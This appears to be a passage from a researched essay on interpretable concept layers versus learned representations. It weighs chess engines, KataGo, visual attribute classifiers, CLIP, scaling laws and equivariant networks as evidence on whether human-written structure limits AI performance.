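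King safety was more elaborate. The program added up a danger score, whose terms included +183 for each weakly defended square around the king and −873 if the attacker had no queen. If the danger *d* exceeded 100, the middle-game penalty was *d*²/4096. Doubling the danger from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore raised the penalty from about 244 points to about 977, which reflects how quickly an attack becomes decisive as more pieces join it. Experts chose the terms, but the project tested and tuned them over huge numbers of games.

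A user could ask the program for a table showing the score of each term. In *uci eval command*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, Robert Pope posted one of these tables for a position in which White had only a king against a king, bishop and pawn. The table gave Black an advantage of about five pawns, yet the final evaluation was almost exactly level. Another user explained that a special rule for this type of endgame had overridden the sum. The position is a well-known draw because the bishop cannot control the square where the pawn would promote. The table was readable but did not show how the program had reached its final evaluation, although someone who knew the code could find the reason.

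On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish project added a neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". It worked from basic inputs, with no terms for mobility or king safety, and had learned to predict the evaluations that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network was stronger than the handwritten evaluation by 92.8 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, in a test of 60,000 games, and by 89.5 points in a test of 40,000. A lead of 92.8 points corresponds to scoring 63%, with a draw counting as half a win.

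At first the network and the handwritten evaluation worked best together. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers soon switched to using the network only when material was fairly balanced and the faster handwritten evaluation otherwise, which gained about 20 Elo. But the handwritten evaluation became less useful as the network improved, and the developers deleted it in July 2023. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that it made up about a quarter of the code and by then contributed roughly 2 Elo. The developers had kept it partly because they hoped it would suggest new network inputs or search improvements, but this "did not materialize". Stockfish 16.1, the first official release without it, used a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, the last ones for which the handwritten evaluation had been used.

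The gap later widened. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Pohl, 2025), Stockfish 16 with its network rated 295 Elo higher than Stockfish 16 with the handwritten evaluation, enough to score about 85% against it. The project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, gives a gap of about 250. Replying to Pohl, Jörg Oster objected that the network did not deserve all the credit, because developers had spent years adapting the search to it. The handwritten evaluation had also been frozen since 2020, and another participant pointed out that its last version from before the network rated almost the same as the one Pohl tested. The widening gap therefore reflects where developers put their effort as well as what each method could do. The first 90 points are harder to explain that way, because they came from a new network playing against handwritten terms that experts had refined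 for more than a decade.

Some players regretted the removal of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) wrote that grandmasters he knew learned useful patterns by comparing the network's evaluations with the weaker handwritten ones. Another had not realised that anyone considered the handwritten evaluation human-like. People who found it useful used it to study the game, but it could not explain the network's output.

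### What KataGo gained from Go knowledge

Human knowledge speeds up learning in KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing itself. David Wu based it on AlphaZero, so it starts from random moves and studies no human games. But besides the positions of the stones, the recent moves and the rules, its network receives a few facts about the position that Go players would recognise. These include how many liberties a group has (the empty points next to it, which an opponent must fill to capture it) and whether a ladder, a common capturing sequence, would succeed. The network also has to predict the final score and which player will own each point at the end.

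Ownership gives the network more precise feedback than the game's result alone. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership map shows the error in that corner. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) measured the value of this and other techniques by removing them one at a time in training runs of about two days.

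| Removed from KataGo | Type | Elo reached | Training time needed to match the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score predictions | Go-specific | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and two minor end-of-game rules | Go-specific | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | General | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Varying the amount of search per move | General | 1242 | 1.37× |
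| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration, with its traces removed from the training data | General | 1276 | 1.25× |

The training speedups from KataGo's Go-specific techniques multiply to a factor of about 2.6, and those from its general techniques to about 3.6. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. David Wu, KataGo's developer, concluded that AlphaZero succeeds without Go-specific inputs but is "far from obsoleting them".

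A factor of 2.6 is useful to someone with 27 graphics processors, as Wu had. But if the computation that the same money buys doubles every eighteen months, the rate Sutton used in his Sequoia Capital interview, waiting about two years would bring the same gain. KataGo's later history shows no sign of the plateau that Sutton would predict. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as the strongest publicly available Go program of the time. By then it had received about thirty times as much training as the original version and still used hand-engineered features. Nobody seems to have trained a version without those features at that scale, so the features may no longer have made much difference, but they clearly had not stopped KataGo from improving.

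The knowledge probably did no obvious harm because of how it enters the network. KataGo receives the liberties and ladders alongside the full board, so training can reduce their influence if they stop being useful. The ownership predictions are readable, but the program does not use them to choose moves. In a strict concept bottleneck, by contrast, the final prediction can use only the named concepts.

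### Which of these structures people could read

Learned features replaced SIFT and HOG because people had written the formulas for SIFT and HOG by hand, and both were already hard to interpret. Their replacement is good evidence against handwritten detectors, which concept bottleneck models don't use, but weak evidence against named concepts. The deformable parts that survived the change of features are slight evidence in favor of named concepts. Harpy and Hearsay-II both relied on readable knowledge, so comparing them could not show whether such knowledge was a handicap. Phonemes were readable units inside systems that learned their probabilities, and speech recognition did eventually rely on them less, but only after decades of success.

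Stockfish's handwritten evaluation is the clearest case of a legible structure losing to a learned one. Its terms had names that players already used, and its developers could measure each one's value to within a few Elo points. A program can also count a knight's moves exactly, whereas the bird model has to estimate whether a beak is hooked. But NNUE replaced both the list of concepts and the handwritten formulas that combined them. A concept layer would keep the list and learn how to combine its terms. To measure how much playing strength is lost by using the concepts alone, someone would have to train a network given only the values of Stockfish's terms and play it against one given the whole board.

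## Visual attributes: describing an image before classifying it

Around 2009, several computer vision groups built systems that described a picture by its attributes before deciding what it showed. Attributes are nameable visual properties, such as "striped" or "has a hooked beak". People chose the attributes, and an algorithm learned to detect each one from labelled examples. Concept bottleneck models divide the work in the same way, so these systems are a much closer precedent for concept layers than MYCIN or SIFT.

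### How direct attribute prediction works

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training photographs. An ordinary classifier cannot do this because it can only choose among the categories it was trained on. But someone who has never seen a zebra can pick one out after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes. Their main method, direct attribute prediction, similarly recognises an animal from a description of its attributes.

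1. The program trains a separate detector for each attribute on photographs of familiar animals. It might learn "striped" from tigers and "has hooves" from horses.
2. People supply a table that lists which attributes each new animal has.
3. Given a photograph, the detectors estimate the probability of each attribute, and the program chooses the animal whose row in the table fits those estimates best.

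Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the last step as choosing the class *c* with the highest value of

∏ₘ *p*(*a*ₘᶜ | *x*) / *p*(*a*ₘᶜ)

Here *x* is the image and *a*ₘᶜ is the table's entry, present or absent, for attribute *m* in class *c*. The numerator is the probability the detector assigns to that entry. The denominator is how common the entry is among the training animals, so even a confident detection barely raises the class's score if the entry is true of almost all of them.

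Suppose the new animals are a leopard, a giant panda and a hippopotamus, and the detectors have processed a photograph of a leopard. The probabilities below are invented. If half the training animals have each attribute, the denominators are the same for every class and don't affect the comparison.

| | Spotted | Furry | Hunts | Swims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors' probability of "yes" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
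| Leopard | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.302 |
| Giant panda | no | yes | no | no | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.086 |
| Hippopotamus | no | no | no | yes | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.002 |

The program correctly answers "leopard". If the animal were lying in dappled shade and the first detector gave "spotted" a probability of only 0.1, the leopard's score would fall to 0.043 and the panda's would rise to 0.259. One confident mistake can change the answer, but a user who looked at the estimates would see which detector was wrong.

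Multiplying the probabilities also treats the attributes as independent, which they rarely are. Animals with flippers usually swim, so a system with detectors for both would count nearly the same evidence twice.

Direct attribute prediction is stricter than the bird model of Koh and colleagues because people also specify how attributes determine the class, and only the attribute detectors are trained. The bird model learns that step from data.

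The test data, Animals with Attributes, became a standard benchmark. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) describes 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind taken from a table that originated in a 1991 cognitive science study. Some attributes, such as "smelly" and "timid", do not show in a photograph, so a detector can only guess at them from the animal's appearance. After training on 40 of the animals, the method identified the other ten with 40.5% accuracy, where random guessing would give 10%. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013) pointed out in *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* that adding another animal took only a new row in the table, with no new training phase.

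### How much a list of names leaves out

Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, measured how much accuracy a system loses when it can use only named attributes. Online workers labelled about 12,000 objects of twenty types for 64 attributes, such as "has wheel", "is furry" and "is cylindrical". The researchers trained detectors for these attributes, then compared two ways of identifying the type of object. A classifier that used colour, texture and edge features directly was right 58.5% of the time. The same kind of classifier, given only the detectors' estimates of the named attributes, was right at most 56.1% of the time.

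Better detectors would have helped only up to a point. A simple classifier trained on the attributes people had marked, instead of the detectors' estimates, still identified the object type only 74% of the time. Some cats and dogs had exactly the same attributes on the list. The researchers therefore added 1,000 unnamed attributes, each of which learned to separate one arbitrary group of objects from another, such as cats from dogs by texture alone. Combining these with the detectors' estimates raised accuracy to 59.4%, slightly above the result for the original features. The unnamed attributes were an early residual channel, carrying what the list had left out. They recovered the lost accuracy but made most of the layer unreadable.

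A detector could also learn something other than the attribute it was named after. Nearly all the wheels in the training photographs were on cars, buses, trains and motorbikes, so a "wheel" detector could do well on familiar objects by detecting metal, and the problem would appear only on something like a wooden carriage. The true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in the training set and only 0.17 in a second set of photographs, but the detectors' outputs for the two attributes still had a correlation of 0.56 on the second set. Farhadi and colleagues reduced this to 0.28 by using only features that distinguished, for example, cars with visible wheels from cars without.

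### Faces described by words and by resemblance

In 2009, a system that used attributes set the record on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a major face recognition benchmark. The benchmark contains news photographs of 5,749 people, and the main task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 detectors for attributes such as age group, hair colour and nose shape. Their system ran the detectors on each photograph separately, and a final classifier compared the two lists of results. The system was right for 83.62% of pairs.

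They also tried "simile" classifiers, because many cues that identify a person are hard to put into words. These measured how closely one part of a face, such as the mouth or eyes, resembled the same part of one of 60 reference people. The simile classifiers needed no attribute labels, only photographs sorted by person, and reached 84.14% accuracy. Combining the two methods gave 85.29%, which cut the previous best system's error rate by almost a third. Human judges scored 99.20%, or 97.53% when they could see little more than the face.

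Learned representations soon did much better. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (2011) reported 91.3% accuracy for a commercial system. Facebook's neural network system, DeepFace, reached 97.35% in 2014. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reported 99.63%, with an error rate about a fortieth of the combined attribute and simile system's.

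FaceNet converts each face into 128 numbers whose meanings nobody specified. Training uses sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of someone else, and adjusts the network until the numbers for the matching pair are closer together than those for the pair that doesn't match. FaceNet's advantage came from learning what to measure rather than from having a far wider layer, since 128 numbers is only about twice as many as 65 attributes.

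Schroff and colleagues also trained FaceNet on far more data, using 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people, under benchmark rules that allowed labelled photographs from outside the benchmark. Kumar and colleagues used a more restrictive version of the test, and their attribute detectors relied on hand-designed image features. *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) gives some idea of how much the data mattered. A single network trained on 495,000 real face images reached 95.31%, well below FaceNet but still ten points above the attributes and similes. None of these comparisons used a modern network to detect the 65 attributes, so the results don't show how much of the remaining gap came from the list itself.

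### Why attributes lost ground

Attributes were expensive to label. Kumar and colleagues needed at least 1,000 examples for each of their 65 attributes. They collected more than 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for less than $5,000, which is affordable for faces, but the work has to be repeated for every new subject. Labelling each category once, as in Animals with Attributes, costs much less than labelling each image. But no attribute table existed for the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 categories, so Xian and colleagues had to leave direct attribute prediction out when they compared methods on it. People also disagreed about the labels. In Farhadi and colleagues' study, pairs of online workers agreed only 84% of the time.

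Another weakness was that direct attribute prediction trained its detectors to get attributes right, although the system's purpose was to get categories right. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, replaced this procedure with one that trained for the final answer. Their method, attribute label embedding, gives each pair of image *x* and class *y* the score

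*F*(*x*, *y*) = *θ*(*x*)ᵀ *W* *φ*(*y*)

where *θ*(*x*) is a list of image features, *φ*(*y*) is the class's row in the human-written attribute table, and *W* is a grid of learned numbers that connects them. Training adjusts *W* until the correct class tends to score highest. On Animals with Attributes, this raised accuracy on the ten unseen animals from 41.0% to 48.5%. On CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues later used for their concept bottleneck, it raised accuracy on 50 unseen species from 12.3% to 26.9%.

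Part of the improvement came from a better table. Label embedding could use graded values, such as the share of people who thought an animal was furry, whereas direct attribute prediction needed a yes or no. With yes-or-no values, label embedding scored at most 44.8% on the animals and 22.8% on the birds.

Label embedding still produces a score for every attribute, but nothing in its training forces the "hooked beak" score to reflect whether a bird has a hooked beak. Akata and colleagues checked how well the scores matched people's labels, using a measure on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the animals, label embedding and direct attribute prediction both scored 72.7%. For the birds, which were harder to classify, label embedding scored 59.4% and direct attribute prediction 64.8%, even though label embedding was better at classifying the birds.

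Xian and colleagues later ran a dozen methods under the same conditions, with features from a deep network. They also chose new test categories, after finding that six of the ten test animals in the usual benchmark were among the ImageNet categories used to train such networks. Structured joint embedding, in the last row below, is closely related to label embedding but penalises mistakes differently during training.

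| Accuracy on unseen categories | Animals with Attributes | CUB birds | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 44.1% | 40.0% | 39.9% |
| Attribute label embedding | 59.9% | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| Structured joint embedding | 65.6% | 53.9% | 53.7% |

All three methods in the table described the categories with the same human-written attributes, so the results count against independently trained detectors and a fixed rule for combining them, but not against the attributes themselves. Akata and colleagues had also tried replacing the attributes with numbers learned from how Wikipedia used each class's name. Accuracy fell to 32.5% on the animals and 16.8% on the birds, so at that scale the human-written attributes still described the classes better.

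Better image features helped the strict method, direct attribute prediction, about as much as they helped label embedding. On the original set of unseen birds, direct attribute prediction's accuracy rose from 12.3% with the SIFT-based features of Akata and colleagues to 37.5% with the deep features of Xian and colleagues. Label embedding's rose from 26.9% to 53.2%. Both methods improved by about 25 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 15. If the attribute layer had limited how much the system gained from better learning underneath it, the gap should have widened. This is only one comparison, at accuracies far below what networks achieve today.

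### Free text replaces the fixed list

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, removed the need for an attribute table. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) objected to training on a fixed list of categories, because the system then needs more labelled data for each concept outside the list. They instead trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet.

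CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Each training step takes 32,768 images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes the possible answers as text, and the program picks the one whose numbers are closest to the image's. This resembles label embedding, except that each answer's numbers come from a trained text network instead of a row of attributes that people specified.

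An earlier system that learned from captions reached only 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled images. CLIP reached about 76%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs on which ResNet-50 had trained. Later image-text models have scored higher. CLIP was already far ahead of attribute-era methods, none of which reached even 1% in Xian and colleagues' test on some 20,000 unseen ImageNet categories, though that task is much harder than choosing among 1,000.

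The sequence fits Sutton's pattern well. Human-written descriptions beat descriptions learned from text while data were scarce, but lost once researchers trained on hundreds of millions of examples. Radford and colleagues also chose their training method for its efficiency. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but a simpler version that ignored word order learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Matching whole captions to images was another four times faster.

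But human concepts remained in the system. People had written the captions, so their knowledge entered through the data, and people also used language to tell the model what to look for. To cover a wide range of subjects, Radford and colleagues collected images using a list of 500,000 search terms, mostly common words and phrases from Wikipedia. The list determined which images the model was trained on, but the model's answers were not limited to those terms. CLIP's success is evidence against fixing a small vocabulary in advance, but much weaker evidence against representing images in terms that people understand.

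### What attributes still offered

Attributes were originally attractive because they could let a system recognize objects from a description, and this worked to some extent. Farhadi and colleagues described twelve new types of object by their attributes alone, and their system identified 32.5% of the photographs correctly. An ordinary classifier using their image features needed about eight example photographs of each type to do as well.

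However, this ability depended heavily on a restriction in the usual tests, which allowed only unfamiliar categories as answers. When Xian and colleagues also allowed the 40 training animals as answers, direct attribute prediction correctly identified 88.7% of photographs of familiar animals but 0.0% of photographs of new ones. Label embedding identified 76.1% and 16.8%, respectively. The attribute detectors had probably learned the combinations typical of familiar animals, so the system mistook new animals for the most similar familiar ones.

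Attributes also let a system report what is odd about an object, such as an aeroplane with no visible wing. Farhadi and colleagues checked 752 reports that an expected attribute was missing and found 68.2% correct. Of 951 reports of an unexpected attribute, 47.3% were correct. In one error, the system mistook a bicycle's handlebars for horns. Users would have needed to check such reports against the picture, but they could have done so quickly, which isn't possible with one of FaceNet's 128 numbers.

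CLIP can also score a photograph against the word "striped", but it does not use that score to decide whether the animal is a zebra, so correcting the score would not change the answer. In direct attribute prediction, the answer depends only on the attributes. If a user corrects "spotted" from 0.1 to 0.7 in the example above, the answer changes from panda back to leopard.

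## How built-in structure limits performance, and when it does not

The second premise of the argument against concept layers is that the human-written specification itself limits performance. Attribute systems, expert systems and handwritten chess evaluations don't establish this, because they all had other disadvantages too. A short mathematical argument settles part of the question. Researchers have tested other parts by training models with and without built-in structure and comparing them as data and computation grow.

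### What a strict concept layer can lose

In a strict concept bottleneck, call the input *X* and the concept values *Z*. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what *Z* can contain:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Here *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The program computes *Z* from *X* alone, so *Z* cannot contain any information about the answer that *X* lacks. The two sides are equal only if the concept values keep all the input's information about the answer.

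Suppose a model has to tell four equally common bird species apart from photographs clear enough to identify each one. It has two concepts, and each can only be "yes" or "no".

| | Hooked beak | Red breast |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson rosella | yes | yes |
| Robin | no | yes |
| Crow | no | no |
| Blackbird | no | no |

The concepts identify the rosella and the robin, but the crow and the blackbird have the same description. Half the photographs show one of these two, and the model can only guess which. Its best possible accuracy is therefore ¼ + ¼ + ½ × ½ = 75%. Identifying one of four equally likely birds takes 2 bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining birds evenly. The concepts supply 1.5 bits on average, because half the time one question remains unanswered. More photographs, a larger network or a perfect beak detector would not raise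 the 75% limit. A network that works directly from the pixels could use the birds' size and reach 100%.

Adding a third concept, "larger than a pigeon", would fix this. Models usually have enough concepts. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow 256 descriptions, enough for 200 species, and the 112 attributes in the bird model of Koh and colleagues allow about 5 × 10³³. The difficulty is choosing concepts whose values differ whenever the answers differ, and if Sutton is right about the complexity of the world, people will always miss some of the concepts needed.

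The inequality applies to every layer of every network, not just to layers built from human concepts. A network that learns to ignore the background, for example, also discards information. But ordinary training keeps whatever helps with the answer, while in a strict concept layer people decide much of what to discard beforehand.

A limit on the best possible accuracy also has no effect on a model that is far below it. In the 2009 experiment by Farhadi and colleagues, people's own labels for the 64 attributes gave 74% accuracy, well above the 58.5% from image features. So better attribute detectors would have helped more than a longer list of attributes, but the same list would seriously restrict a modern network that could get well past 74% without it. A list can therefore start to limit accuracy years after it was written, once the rest of the system improves.

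The 75% limit in the example depends on exact yes-or-no values. If the concept values are graded, the network can get around the limit through leakage. For example, training might lead it to give crows 0.02 for "hooked beak" and blackbirds 0.04, and the final step could learn to separate them by this difference. A residual channel gets around the limit more explicitly.

### Three costs that grow differently

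The bird example says nothing about computation, which is what the bitter lesson is about. For many models, the loss (a measure of prediction error) falls with training computation *C* roughly as

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*⁻ᵃ

*L*∞ is the floor, the loss that remains however much computation the model gets. *A* is the removable error when *C* = 1, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly that error shrinks as *C* grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a curve of this kind, without a floor, to transformer language models and found an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation.

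Built-in structure could worsen any of the three quantities. The compute penalty, which is how many times more training computation a constrained model needs to match an unconstrained one, behaves differently in each case.

If only *A* rises, the penalty is the ratio of the new *A* to the old one, all raised to the power 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.05, a 2% rise in *A* requires 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5, times the computation at every scale. If the exponent falls from *a* to *b* while *A* stays the same, the penalty is *C* raised to the power *a*/*b* − 1. For exponents of 0.05 and 0.045, that power is 1/9, so the penalty is about 2.2 at *C* = 1,000 and 4.6 at *C* = 1,000,000. The table adds a third model with a higher floor. The unconstrained model has *A* = 1 and *a* = 0.05, and the columns show how much computation it has used.

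| Change to the constrained model | *C* = 1 | *C* = 1,000 | *C* = 1,000,000 | *C* = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is 2% larger | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| *a* is 0.045 instead of 0.05 | 1.0× | 2.2× | 4.6× | 10× |
| *L*∞ is 0.02 higher | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.3× | 3.2× |

The higher floor has a small effect in this range, but it is the only change whose penalty becomes infinite. Once the unconstrained model's loss drops below the constrained model's floor, no amount of computation lets the constrained model catch up. With a floor 0.02 higher, this happens only at around *C* = 10³⁴, which is far more computation than is realistic. But the half bit that the bird concepts lose raises the floor by about 0.35 nats, the usual unit for loss, and the unconstrained model then drops below it at about *C* = 1.6 billion.

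The argument against concept layers holds only if their disadvantage keeps growing with compute, which requires a higher floor or a smaller exponent. A larger *A* only multiplies the compute needed by a fixed factor. At Sutton's eighteen-month doubling rate, hardware progress makes up for a factor of 1.5 in less than eleven months. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a small, fixed offset of this kind for language models with a concept module.

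The three effects are hard to tell apart in practice. Many experiments cover no more than a thousandfold range of computation, and over that range the curves with exponents of 0.05 and 0.045 come to differ by only 3.5% in loss. Better tuning of one model could easily hide or create a gap that small.

### Which differences between models change the exponent

Some differences in design do change the exponent, and the clearest case in language models does not involve human concepts. Before the transformer, the standard network for language was the LSTM ("long short-term memory"). It processes one word at a time and stores information from earlier words in a fixed-length list of numbers, whereas a transformer can go back to any earlier word in its input. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both and subtracted an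 assumed floor of 1.9 from their losses. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues undid four later improvements to the transformer, including one to how it represents word order, the exponent barely changed; those improvements had lowered the constant. The LSTM result is still a warning for concept layers, because it suggests that forcing information through a narrow channel can slow a model's improvement even when training determines what goes through.

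Small models can also mislead researchers about which design is better. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten kinds of language model at several sizes. At the second-smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, scored 66.2 on a set of language tasks, against 65.3 for the ordinary transformer. At the largest size, it scored 78.3 against 81.5. Going from medium to large improved the ordinary transformer's result on its pre-training text by 8.4%, but improved the Performer, which uses a cheaper approximation to attention, by only 2.7%. Of the ten, the ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best model at every size. Sutton describes the same pattern, in which a design helps early and falls behind later, but the designs in this study encode very little knowledge of language.

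Other evidence suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements of the text alone to predict how fast loss falls with more training text. One is how quickly the correlation between two words fades with distance, and the other is how much easier the next word becomes to predict with more preceding context. The formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched results from two styles of language model on two collections of text. If the data fix the exponent, a modest constraint on the model should mostly affect the constant. However, both styles were transformers with no strict bottleneck, and the formula applies when text, rather than computation, is scarce.

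### Convolution against transformers

Convolution was the main human assumption about images that remained after the switch to deep networks, and in 2020 it seemed likely to disappear too. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. Apart from the cutting, almost nothing built into the network reflects that images are two-dimensional. The network has to learn which patches are neighbours, and it did so in training, because the numbers it used to mark each patch's position ended up with a clear row-and-column structure.

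The transformers did worse than ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, after pre-training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better after pre-training on 300 million. In a more controlled test on subsets of the larger collection, a transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar computation when both had 9 million images, and better with 90 million or more. The ResNets also levelled off sooner. With plenty of data, the transformers needed between a half and a quarter of the computation to reach the same performance. Hybrids, which fed convolutional features into a transformer, had a slight advantage with little computation that vanished with more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where "inductive bias" means much the same as a prior.

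The evidence from convolutional networks supports the bitter lesson less well than it first appeared to. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that borrowed many design choices from transformers. After pre-training on a large dataset, it performed as well as or better than Swin Transformers of similar size and ran slightly faster, though Swin Transformers also have some local image structure built in.

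In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pre-trained an older family of convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The largest model reached 90.3% on ImageNet, or 90.4% with an extra technique in the final stage of training. They estimated that a Vision Transformer that scored 90.2% would need about 120,000 core hours on the same chips, and another that scored 90.3% would need 130,000. The comparison is approximate because the convolutional networks were tuned for those chips and the transformers were trained on a slightly different set of images.

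Many papers that favoured transformers compared them with the original 2015 ResNet design, and the largest transformers were trained with far more computation than any convolutional network. Much of convolution's apparent disadvantage therefore came from unequal training and older designs. Convolution's assumption that the same small pattern can matter anywhere in an image did not raise the floor noticeably or reduce the exponent enough to show up at these budgets.

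Smith and colleagues write that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is a fair reading of the lesson, but the result counts against premise 2, which requires the built-in structure to hurt performance. Transformers have nevertheless replaced convolution in much of computer vision. One practical reason is that the same components can process both text and images. A structure can therefore fall out of use without having limited performance.

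### Symmetry in physical models

Physics offers a cleaner test of built-in structure, because people sometimes know for certain that an assumption is true. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms and leaves its energy unchanged. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network is built so that its output satisfies *f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*) for any rotation *g*.

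In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, which otherwise requires computationally intensive quantum calculations. They used 34 million training examples and assumed the floor was about zero. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Computation needed to halve the error |
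|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Has to learn it | 0.142 | 132× |
| MC-EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55× |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 15× |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6× |

The advantage of built-in structure grew with computation, contrary to what the bitter lesson suggests. The networks also differ in ways other than how they treat rotation. GemNet-OC, for example, lets each message depend on four atoms at once. But the exponent also improved within eSEN when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh allowed more detailed geometric quantities and kept the rest of the design the same. The networks ranked in the same order when they measured actual training time, which matters because equivariant networks often use graphics processors inefficiently.

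They also tried teaching the symmetry to the plain network instead of building it in. During training, they penalised the network for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent did not change, and processing the copies meant that training took about six times as much compute. In the equation, teaching the symmetry raised *A*, while building it in increased *a*. The same knowledge can therefore affect scaling differently depending on how it is added to the model.

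These experiments ran at academic scale, and every model fit in a single graphics processor's memory. They also left out standard transformers, the most obvious competitor, because these became unstable when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to scale them for this task.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two transformers that predicted how rigid objects move as they fall and collide. One was a standard transformer, and the other was equivariant, meaning that symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections was built in. The equivariant model had about half the loss at every compute budget tested, and the standard model would have needed roughly 13 times as much computation to match it. The fitted exponents for how loss fell with computation were 0.268 for the standard model and 0.236 for the equivariant one, but their 95% confidence intervals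 overlapped.

Here symmetry seems to have improved the constant without changing the exponent. If the central estimates were exact, the standard transformer would overtake the equivariant one at about 10²⁷ operations. The largest budget in the study was 10¹⁹, so the experiment can't show whether that would happen. The study also counted idealised operations, and two models with the same count could differ in real training time by as much as a factor of ten. When data were scarce, training the standard model on randomly transformed copies of the examples made it as data-efficient as the equivariant model, provided it went through the data thousands of times.

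Outside such controlled tests, designers have sometimes chosen networks without built-in symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues cite prominent models of protein structure and molecular shape, including AlphaFold 3. *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* suggests that this partly reflects the available hardware. Current chips run transformers so efficiently that they get many more training steps for the same budget, and a network trained for that long often becomes approximately equivariant without built-in symmetry. On this explanation, networks with built-in symmetry perform worse because they run slowly, even though the symmetry they assume is correct.

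Researchers also keep putting structure back into models. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether models that work through language can replace specialised ones for data such as graphs, proteins and time series. Researchers in several fields first tried a language-based model and then added components to handle the missing structure, so specialisation was "relocated rather than eliminated". In one study of graphs, changing how the graph was written as text shifted accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee selected the papers alone, so the selection may be biased.

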